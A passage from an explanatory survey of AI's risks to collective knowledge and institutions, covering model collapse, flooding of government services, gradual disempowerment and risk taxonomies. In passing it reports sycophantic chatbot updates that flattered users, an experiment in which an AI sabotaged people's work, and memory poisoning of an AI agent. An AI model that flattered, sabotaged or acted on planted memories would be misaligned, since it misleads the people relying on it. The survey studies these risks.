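The remedy based on the model is also contentious. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, it is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. Less accurate advice would harm people who need help now, such as patients. In the model, by contrast, better ways to pool what people learn always improve welfare and make collapse less likely.

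*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that averages people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. If the system updates too quickly, it mostly repeats views it has already influenced, and no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn across different social networks. Separate systems for particular communities or topics do reliably help, because an error in one doesn't spread to the others. However, people in the model get no new evidence after the start, so the model leaves out the most obvious way to correct a shared mistake.

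### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the progressive decline of AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Rare material tends to disappear first. If a model is trained on 1,000 case files and only one mentions an unusual type of valve, the model may never mention that valve, and a successor trained on its output would not learn that it exists.

Model collapse depends largely on whether the original data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, errors increased, and by the eighth round one model was producing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. In image models, keeping the old data slowed the decline but did not stop it,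 and details such as glasses disappeared from generated faces.

A simplified mathematical model helps explain the difference. If each round's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, each new round is a smaller part of the whole, and the added errors shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Their sum never exceeds about 1.65 times the first round's error.

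By late 2026, theoretical results were even more reassuring. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) study a model whose old training data is kept while each round adds a mixture of real and generated data, with nothing to mark which is which, much like text collected from the web. They prove that any fixed share of real data, however small, is enough for the model to converge on the true distribution. The share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. But learning slows once more than half of each new batch is synthetic, and it becomes extremely slow as the synthetic share approaches 100%. The proof concerns a simple bell-shaped distribution, though experiments with an image model gave similar results.

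Researchers still disagree about model collapse, partly because they define it differently. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) identifies eight definitions, some of them contradictory, and argues that popular warnings of impending catastrophe are based on a misreading of the evidence. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines a model as collapsed if it is much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model could have collapsed even if its errors have stopped growing.

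*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that whether models trained recursively on synthetic data collapse depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how fast the training set grows. Leading models have continued to improve while the web has filled with AI text, so a general collapse does not look imminent. The loss of rare material is harder to rule out, because a model's average performance can improve while it gets worse on unusual cases.

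### How to break a loop

The easiest remedy is to record where the institution looked as well as what it found. The water agency can then calculate faults per inspection. Ensign and colleagues show that an institution can make a similar correction without changing its software, by filtering the records it gives the software. If 90% of visits go to one of two areas, the institution discards 90% of the discoveries made there and 10% of those made in the other. In simulations using data from Oakland, California, this brought the forecasts of PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the true crime rates.

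No calculation can make up for missing data from places that nobody visits, so the agency should also choose some inspections at random. Estimating a fault rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 380 random inspections in each district, far more than the agency's 100. The agency could collect them over several years or accept a rougher estimate. A bank could similarly lend to a few applicants it would normally reject, but it would lose money on some of them. Random choice is not always acceptable. For example, a hospital could not withhold urgent treatment to test its risk scores.

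The equivalent for loops between people and chatbots is to vary people's exposure to the model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run randomised trials with their own users. A company could, for example, give an update to some users months before others and compare how the diversity of ideas changes in each group. Using several models may also help, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues. It would help less if the models shared many of the same errors, as those in the hiring studies did.

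Fresh observation works only if it is independent of the loop. Residents who read an AI summary about North's bad pipes may start to notice and report every drip, and their complaints would then reproduce the agency's mistake. Records kept outside the loop are a better check. The agency could install pressure sensors in both districts and store their readings where the complaint and repair systems can't alter or summarise them. An AI developer could similarly keep a dated collection of human writing from before chatbots became common. Such a collection can reveal what later models have lost, but it contains nothing about what has happened since, so developers also need people who continue to observe the world and write about it.

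## Effects on institutions and the route to catastrophe

When the water agency relies on misleading records, residents can still complain, appeal or vote for someone who promises to fix the pipes. AI could also weaken those means of correction. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) examines how this might happen to governments, courts and regulators.

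### Institutions as information processors

Their model borrows from political science of the 1960s and divides an institution's work into three stages:

- *Input:* people send demands and information by voting, suing, petitioning, protesting or commenting on proposed rules.
- *Processing:* officials, legislators and judges sort what they receive, weigh it and decide.
- *Feedback:* the institution announces its decisions and reasons in a form that people can understand, contest and use the next time they take part.

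The stages must also stay connected. An agency that collects thousands of comments and publishes careful explanations still governs badly if the comments don't affect its decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI could damage the stages or the links between them.

| Failure mode | Where it acts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Public opinion, which supplies the input | People who rely on similar models draw on a narrower range of ideas |
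| Belief reinforcement | Public opinion, which supplies the input | Agreeable assistants with long memories make their users' beliefs harder to revise |
| Congested bureaucracy | Processing | Officials receive more than they can read |
| Epistemic flood | Processing | Content arrives faster than anyone can check and correct it |
| Unauditable authority | Accountability | Nobody can reconstruct the reasons for a decision |
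| Normative centralisation | Authority over decisions | Public bodies adopt a model developer's values along with its model |
| Power concentration | All stages | Institutions come to need citizens less and AI providers more |

The evidence on homogenisation and reinforcement is the mixed evidence on locked-in beliefs and sycophancy. The other five failure modes concern whole institutions.

Institutions can misread the public even when every submission is honest. A planning officer who received a well-argued ten-page letter could once assume that a resident had cared enough to spend an evening writing it. With a chatbot, a resident can now produce the same letter in a few minutes. The officer can still judge the argument, but can no longer tell from the letter's length and polish how strongly the resident feels.

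### Agencies flooded with submissions

Many public services cope with demand partly because applying is tedious. Suppose an office can decide 100 appeals a week and receives 95. If AI makes appeals easier to write and their number rises by 10%, the office receives 104.5 a week, and its backlog grows by about 234 a year. Longer appeals can also create a backlog, because staff decide fewer of them each week.

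*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 2,288 services across 12 countries and identifies 84 cases in which officials or another credible source blamed AI for a surge in demand. In 87% of these, the main cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, adds that complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025.

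These cases make it likely that AI is adding to the load, but they don't show by how much. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. Tenants may have had more to complain about, and an office with a backlog may prefer to blame AI. But the study also missed any surge that nobody had publicly linked to AI. The strain so far has been moderate.

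Court filings are a more direct measure because researchers can examine the text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The researchers calibrated their method on filings that cited invented cases, which were almost certainly AI-written. Calibration matters because one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings.

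According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, the growth is concentrated among people who represent themselves. Some of them presumably have good claims they could not have written up before. A longer queue may therefore partly reflect needs that previously never reached the courts.

A mass comment campaign may have influenced a regulator's decision in Southern California, although AI may not have been involved. In June 2025, the region's air regulator voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. As Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, which advertised itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Staff later contacted 172 of the supposed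 senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters.

CiviClick's chief executive denies that the campaign used AI. According to GovTech, he told Campaigns & Elections that the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. If so, 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which means many of the messages could be genuine. Five replies are too few to settle the question, and nobody can tell how the board would have voted without the emails.

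Simple design faults can also mislead the public about how many people have commented on a proposed rule. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone commenting on the US government's website could state how many people their comment represented, up to 999,999. When they tested this on one proposal, its count jumped from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about research grants when the true number was about 164,000.

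The number of comments should matter less to an agency than to reporters. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that US administrative law doesn't require agencies to consider volume, only the substance of the arguments. But staff still have to find the useful comments among the rest, and a large number of comments may impress elected or appointed board members.

### When checking costs more than producing

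In January 2024, a robocall with a synthetic version of President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary and "save their vote" for November. It reached an estimated 25,000 people, and investigators in several states had to trace the source. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the case to illustrate an *epistemic flood*, in which plausible content is much easier to make than to check and correct. The case is good evidence of that imbalance, but weaker evidence that society loses track of the truth, because the authorities did identify the call as fake.

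Courts have the same problem with invented legal citations. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that a tracker kept by an English barrister had reached 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases by October 2026. That is a small number for a whole legal system, but it excludes cases that nobody noticed. Checking whether a cited case exists is also unusually easy, while weak arguments take longer to deal with. Wilkins (2026), in *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*, reports that three Florida judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

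Software can filter submissions, but any filter will miss some fakes and reject some real comments. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 comments from residents and 9,000 that one company generated in the names of invented people. A filter that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of the real comments would leave 950 real ones and 450 fakes, so almost a third of what officials read would still be fake. Fifty residents would also have their comments rejected, probably without knowing it. A stricter filter would catch more fakes but also reject more real comments.

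### Decisions nobody can audit

People who want to challenge an official decision need to know the reasons for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI makes this harder in three ways. A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, and lawyers can't cross-examine it as they would an official. There can be too many decisions for anyone to review each one. And the developer may refuse access to the model, citing trade secrecy.

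They support this more with argument than with cases. The nearest example is Kyle Behm, the job-seeker who eventually learned that one hiring algorithm was behind his rejections, so that system was hard but not impossible to audit. It was also a private system, and courts can often demand more of a government than of a private company.

As with hiring algorithms, investigators can also test a model directly, for instance by changing an applicant's age and running the model again. The test requires access to the model and a record of its inputs, so secrecy and poor record-keeping may be more serious obstacles than the model's complexity. Legislators can address both, for example by requiring agencies to log the model version, instructions and sources used for each decision. Having a person sign off on each decision is a weaker safeguard, because reviewers often defer to the model's scores.

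### Authority passing to model providers

A government that depends on another country's technology can lose access to it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare AI to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and identify three points of control: chip supply, the cloud companies that run models, and the models themselves. US chip export controls are a well-documented example of the first.

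Institutions that use AI models also depend, less obviously, on the rules developers write for how a model should behave, including which requests it refuses and how it discusses contested subjects. A ministry that uses the model to draft policy advice gets these rules too, although no voter or official chose them. This can happen even when the model works as its developer intended.

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 shows how quickly one company's choice can reach everyone who uses its model. Any civil servant who asked ChatGPT for advice before OpenAI withdrew the update may have received flattering answers because of a change no government had approved. The episode is weak evidence of political authority passing to a company, though, because the change was a mistake with no political aim.

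Governments can also adjust a provider's defaults, buy from several providers, or run open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Governments with few technical staff are the least likely to do any of this. A government that adapts its own model still needs chips and has to decide whose values the model should follow.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Failures like these would make government worse, but worse government is not a catastrophe. The most developed argument for how they could lead to one concerns *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence over society through step-by-step replacement of human participation by AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

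1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
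5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to influence events or even to obtain necessities, perhaps permanently.

All of this can happen without an AI system seizing power or disobeying its owner, as long as companies and governments keep choosing AI because it is cheaper or better and those that refuse fall behind.

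Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Measured economic output could still grow rapidly, because businesses would be selling to one another and to the owners of AI.

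States need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and clerks. Rulers who depend on their citizens' taxes have reason to educate and listen to them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. The best evidence that this dependence matters comes from *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A government that funded itself by taxing AI companies and kept order with AI surveillance might be similarly unaccountable.

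But Norway has large oil reserves and remains democratic. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and still have considerable political influence, because they vote. Formal rights can therefore protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, at least where those rights were secure beforehand and the rest of the population still works. No country has tested whether they would protect a whole population that had become economically unnecessary.

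The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideologies that ruined their followers used to be limited because they needed living people to spread them, but AI systems could keep producing and spreading them without those people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts became available as training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly through machines, although the harm was slight and developers now usually train their models not to behave that way.

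Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state will not necessarily repair a failing economy, because influence between systems can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. Repairs can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone with payments, people do not starve, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that in the past, people who lost influence in one area could use another, for instance by striking when they could not vote. AI could weaken several of these forms of influence at once.

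The claim that societies serve people "fairly well" is disputable. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. People's ability to judge public affairs may also have been declining before chatbots became common. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023.

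This objection could strengthen or weaken the case for concern. If institutions were already weak, AI would have to erode them less before they failed. But people were doing nearly all the work in the years that Gilens and Page studied, and majorities still often did not get the policies they wanted. The need for people's labour may therefore protect their interests less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, in which case losing that protection would also matter less.

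### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* AI catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms gradually weaken economic and political structures until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a financial crash that a country would once have survived might then permanently bring down its government.

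Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it doesn't require a final shock. People could lose their influence while shops stay stocked and elections continue. The distinction between sudden and slow catastrophes matters for prevention. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, but a harm that builds up gradually may have no single release or decision that anyone would think to stop.

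Kasirzadeh's final shock need not come from AI. A society that sees and judges badly may mishandle an epidemic, a war or a financial crisis. In the simplest terms:

yearly risk of catastrophe = chance of a major danger × chance that society fails to contain it

Suppose a major danger arises in 2% of years and institutions fail to contain 5% of such dangers. The yearly risk of an uncontained danger is then 0.1%, or about 5% over 50 years. If weaker institutions fail in 25% of cases, the 50-year risk rises to about 22%, even though major dangers arise no more often. These invented numbers illustrate how institutional erosion that seems tolerable in ordinary years could matter a great deal over time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI itself, since regulators who can't process evidence would struggle to control more dangerous systems.

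This route to catastrophe is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video showed Ukraine's president calling for surrender. The government had to spend time refuting it during the crisis, but did so quickly. AI can also make institutions less likely to fail. A health ministry that uses it to find an unusual cluster of symptoms among thousands of reports may stop an outbreak that tired staff would have missed.

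### Whether institutions can adapt in time

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. They separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and reorganising workplaces around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. On this view, institutions have time to notice problems and respond.

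Government use of AI fits this account fairly well. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had responded to floods by adopting AI tools in a quarter of the cases they studied, but these tools nearly always handled a single step, such as detecting forged medical certificates. The public has taken up chatbots much faster. Slow adoption inside government probably delays disempowerment, but it makes flooding worse because applicants have tools that the officials reading their applications lack.

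Institutions do adapt. The US government removed the faulty question from its comment form in September 2026, about two months after Marcum and Haddad publicised it. Governments had responded in some way in 56% of the flooding cases, and Schmitz and colleagues expect the available measures to stop most floods. However, the quickest measures make services harder to use. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation. Fees and in-person appointments can keep an agency's workload manageable, but they deter poor people most.

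Better options, such as redesigned forms and secure digital identity, take years to introduce, so Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments identify their most exposed services now, starting with those that offer money and have complicated applications. But more capacity will not necessarily produce better decisions. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that agencies whose incentives stay the same may use AI to write better-looking justifications.

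Law can correct some errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that courts are cracking down on filings with AI mistakes. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former US officials warn judges may overturn regulations written with AI help. Legal correction works best when someone can identify the error and afford to sue. It works less well against a slow loss of influence in which nobody breaks a law, and AI is flooding courts along with other institutions.

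Competition gives AI companies a reason to fix products that customers dislike, and it gives governments a choice of suppliers. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that it drives the replacement of people, since a company or country that keeps slower human decision-makers may lose to one that doesn't. They think limits on AI would need international agreement for this reason. They acknowledge that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing disempowerment altogether.

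### Online deliberation and citizen panels

Some institutions could make their consultations harder to flood by using structured online deliberation, in which participants vote on short statements instead of sending letters. Software groups people by how they voted and highlights statements that win support across the groups. Sending the same argument 10,000 times then achieves little, but someone with many fake accounts could still distort the votes, so the organisers have to verify that participants are real people.

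Randomly chosen citizen panels solve this problem differently, because nobody can volunteer for them. They can also represent public opinion better than a much larger number of comments. If 447 people are a truly random sample, the share who support a proposal will usually be within about five percentage points of the share in the whole population. A campaign recruited the people who sent the 20,000 emails to the California regulator, so the emails are almost no evidence of what the region's 17 million residents think. But many people decline to join panels, and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

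Taiwan used a panel of that size, 447 citizens, in 2024, when fake adverts impersonating public figures were spreading on social media. The citizens met in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. They favoured making platforms liable for such adverts over having officials judge content. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the resulting law passed with support from several parties and that impersonation adverts fell by 94% within a year.

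The case shows that a panel can produce a usable proposal quickly, but not that the panel caused the fall in adverts. A ministry might have written a similar law alone, and there was no comparison group to show whether adverts would have fallen without the law.

AI can also mediate these panels. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which participants preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators. A popular statement can still omit a minority's view, but participants have just taken part in the discussion and can object. In similar experiments, members of the public drafted rules for AI models, and the resulting models were about as safe as those with developers' rules and showed less bias. Such drafting could return some authority over a model's values to the public if developers or governments agree to use the results.

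Panels are less useful for finding facts. If one engineer points out that a proposed rule would ban a necessary safety valve, her comment matters even if few people agree with it, but a random sample of 447 residents would probably not include her.

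## Categories of risk

Researchers classify AI risks in several ways, and how a problem is classified affects who has to deal with it. Suppose a news feed keeps showing people posts that make them angry. Propagandists may be planting the posts, the ranking algorithm may favor such posts by mistake, or platforms may be competing for attention and unable to stop without losing users to rivals. Moderators can remove propagandists and engineers can change the algorithm, but competition between platforms may require a law.

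### Responsibility and intent

Critch and Russell classify societal-scale harms by who created the technology and what its creators intended. The classification uses five yes-or-no questions, asked in order. The first "no" determines the type, and a case with five yeses is Type 6.

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example of mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Employers and police all use a free tool that predicts who will be arrested. People it marks down can't find work, and some turn to theft (evaluation) |
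| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | A small advice chatbot becomes hugely popular, and groups of friends quit their jobs together (evaluation) |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant teaches its users to distrust one another (perception) |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company's automated tests favour whatever makes users need its assistant more, and managers ignore staff who object (evaluation) |
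| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals alter a therapy chatbot so that its advice traumatises people (evaluation) |
| (Yes to all five) | 6. State weaponisation | An occupying army uses AI to find and change land records (memory) |

The first five examples adapt fictional ones from the paper, and the last is also invented.

An email assistant drafts replies and privately tells the user why each one is a good idea. When Julia invites the user to a party, it suggests asking to arrive an hour late. It adds that there is no need to mention the earlier plans with Kevin, because Julia might be jealous or offended. The software learns from which drafts people send, and people send more drafts when the software makes them nervous. After some years, many people have become secretive and easily offended. The company measured how much people used the tool, and wishes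 it had also asked them how they felt about their email.

The advice chatbot does well in a six-month trial that doesn't include whole groups of friends. Its advice to "get some distance" from stress is harmless to one person, but when everyone in a group hears it, they encourage one another to act on it. Trials that recruit people separately would miss this kind of harm.

A product can also change type as its maker learns more. OpenAI seems not to have expected harm from the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, which makes the update Type 3. If the company had kept the update after learning of the harm, the update would have become Type 4. One weakness of this approach is that a product can stay in Type 3 indefinitely if its maker never looks for harm and outsiders don't audit it.

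General-purpose models are hard to classify because the questions are about a technology's creators. If a propagandist uses an ordinary chatbot to write fake news, the propagandist intends harm but the developer doesn't. That looks like Type 5, but Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2. The categories also have no obvious place for an organisation that buys a good system and uses it badly, such as a clinic that deletes every recording before anyone can check the notes.

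### Structural risk

A *structural risk* arises from how technology, incentives and institutions interact, without anyone intending the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, introduced the idea because most discussions divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the system or the system failing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare AI to the railways before the First World War, which ran as intended and were not misused. Some historians argue that interlocking railway timetables helped cause the war by forcing governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all.

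Their test is to imagine one person or company behaving differently. If the risk would stay about the same, its cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Publishers that block web archives such as the Wayback Machine are an example involving memory. If one publisher stopped blocking them, that would save only its own pages. A faulty hiring model used by many employers may do equally widespread harm, but its developer could correct the fault for every applicant at once, so by this test the fault is closer to an accident.

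Incentives can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers, who felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars.

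*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that structural risks can overlap with misuse and accidents. Reserving the term for cases where structural causes are especially important would give the category vague boundaries, since most harms have some incentive behind them.

### How collective knowledge declines

An *epistemic risk* is a risk to the capacity of people and societies to form accurate beliefs and reason well. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, classify these risks by mechanism. They identify three:

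- *Persuasion and manipulation* include deliberate political or commercial manipulation as well as unintended harms such as sycophancy.
- *Cognitive offloading* to AI differs in kind, they argue, from reliance on earlier technologies, and could lead to cognitive decline.
- *Feedback loops* between people and AI, or between AI systems, narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to strengthen one another. For instance, someone who leaves their thinking to a chatbot may have fewer arguments of their own when it tries to persuade them. What they then write may become training data for the next model.

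The evidence is strongest for persuasion, at least in the short term. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet established that conversational AI causes lasting cognitive offloading. The randomised experiments on lost practice mostly measured performance within minutes. Yang and colleagues think feedback loops are already making ideas more similar, but the study of ChatGPT users found that the diversity of concepts fell in one group and rose in another.

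Classifying risks by mechanism is useful when nobody knows what the people behind a system intended. For example, it is worth measuring how far a chatbot shifts opinions whether its slant comes from a propagandist or from careless training. Classifying by mechanism also makes benefits easier to see, because the same ability to persuade can correct a false belief. Yang and colleagues think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, but that this won't happen by default.

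### Survey and official lists

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at MIT, collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and sorts them by cause and by type of harm. It attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, while the rest involve both or are unclear. Intended and unintended harms each make up 35%. The repository groups the types of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

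The risks of mediation fall under several of these domains. False information comes under misinformation, influence campaigns under malicious actors, biased scoring under discrimination, and overreliance under human-computer interaction. Separating the risks this way makes it easy to miss how they affect one another, and Slattery and colleagues note that the repository does not capture such effects. Risks from interactions between AI systems appeared in only 7% of the classifications they reviewed.

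A category can also rest on a doubtful explanation. The repository's subdomain for the loss of shared reality describes highly personalised AI-generated misinformation that creates filter bubbles. But the Facebook data suggest that complete filter bubbles are uncommon. The algorithm on X changed opinions partly by promoting political activists, whose posts need not be AI-generated or false, so this effect fits the description poorly.

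The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places manipulation under malicious use, misleading advice under malfunctions, and threats to human autonomy, including automation bias, under systemic risks. A flattering chatbot could belong in all three. The report's section on manipulation includes sycophancy that training produces by accident, although the term "malicious use" suggests that someone intends harm.

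The 2026 edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered. Discriminatory hiring scores therefore have no category of their own. The dependence of many industries on a few models appears in the chapter on managing risks instead.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) uses "systemic" for risks that result from widespread use of AI across society, while the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon could therefore pose a systemic risk under the Act but count as malicious use in the report.

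### Three functions and three causes

The next table combines the three functions with three causes. "Documented" means that something happened outside an experiment, not that it harmed a whole society.

| | Deliberate misuse | A system pursuing the wrong goal | Unintended aggregate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A journalist publishes a false claim about himself, and Google's AI repeats it. *Documented* | Twitter ranks posts by predicted engagement and shows people political posts they want less. *Documented* | AI answers reduce publishers' income until there is less good material to summarise. *Hypothetical, though an experiment shows the lost clicks* |
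| Evaluation | Someone builds a writing assistant to favour one side, and its users' opinions shift. *Experiment* | ChatGPT learns to please its users and flatters them. *Documented* | Several firms use one hiring algorithm, and all of them reject the same applicant. *Documented in one case* |
| Memory | An attacker plants false entries in an AI agent's memory, which changes its answers. *Experiment* | A chatbot that aims to agree with a witness gives the witness false memories. *Experiment* | Institutions copy one AI-written mistake until it looks like independent confirmation. *Hypothetical* |

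The documented cases are weak evidence of harm to whole societies. The journalist's false claim about eating hot dogs was a demonstration, and OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering model within days. Bengio and colleagues report that when AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little evidence that people had widely shared the content. Of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading, only about 1% is classified as AI-generated. That is fairly reassuring about public posts, but other people can't see private chatbot conversations to flag misleading content in them.

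Experiments suggest that deliberate misuse could do more damage. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, 108 people worked on realistic tasks with 40,000-word documents. An AI trying to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The experiment had no human saboteur for comparison, and a dishonest colleague might have done as much damage.

Aggregate effects are the hardest to document because they involve many organisations and build up slowly. Marchal and colleagues describe a possible case in which one AI system reports a news item and others repeat it until it contaminates the sources that people and machines use to check facts. This could happen even if each system summarised its sources correctly.

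### The gap around memory

None of the memory cases in the table is documented. This may mean that the danger is small or that few people are looking for it. None of the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository is specifically about false or missing records. The closest are privacy, which mostly concerns systems that reveal too much, and transparency, which concerns decisions that nobody can explain. The false information subdomain could cover false records, but its description does not mention them.

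Other classifications also lack a category for memory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes "epistemic erosion" and "enfeeblement" among the risks that accumulate slowly, but has no heading for memory. Cognitive offloading, as Yang and colleagues use it, could cover a doctor who leaves note-taking to software, but a false penicillin allergy in those notes would also mislead later doctors who had offloaded nothing. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, auditors learn little about automated companies because the companies leave no records that people can easily read. The missing records help explain why oversight fails, but Critch and Russell do not classify them as a type of risk.

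Singh's *Epistemic Destabilization* presents a theoretical model in which AI produces claims faster than peer reviewers and other experts can check them, so a society's store of knowledge grows while the evidence behind it weakens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that existing frameworks miss damage to institutions' ability to function, and their seven failure modes are meant to cover it.

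The gap may exist because lists of AI risks tend to start with what a system does when someone uses it. A bad record may do no harm until someone relies on it years later. By then, people may blame the official who made the decision rather than the software that wrote the file.

### Counting one harm twice

Overlapping categories cause problems when people add up risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about the repository's 24 subdomains. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic norms. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, and the experts may have imagined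 very different events.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

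Splitting a risk into separate categories can also make it seem less important. When the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, while 22.1% included large-scale disinformation and influence and 21.6% included the loss of a shared reality. Between 22% and 44% chose at least one of the last two, depending on how many chose both, so a single category combining them might have ranked first.

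*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that false information can obstruct the response to other disasters, which makes its harm especially easy to count twice. If an estimate of pandemic deaths already includes people who refused treatment because of false claims, adding those deaths to the toll of misinformation counts them again. The paper recommends studying how false information affects a society's ability to coordinate and respond, instead of measuring harm by the amount of synthetic content.

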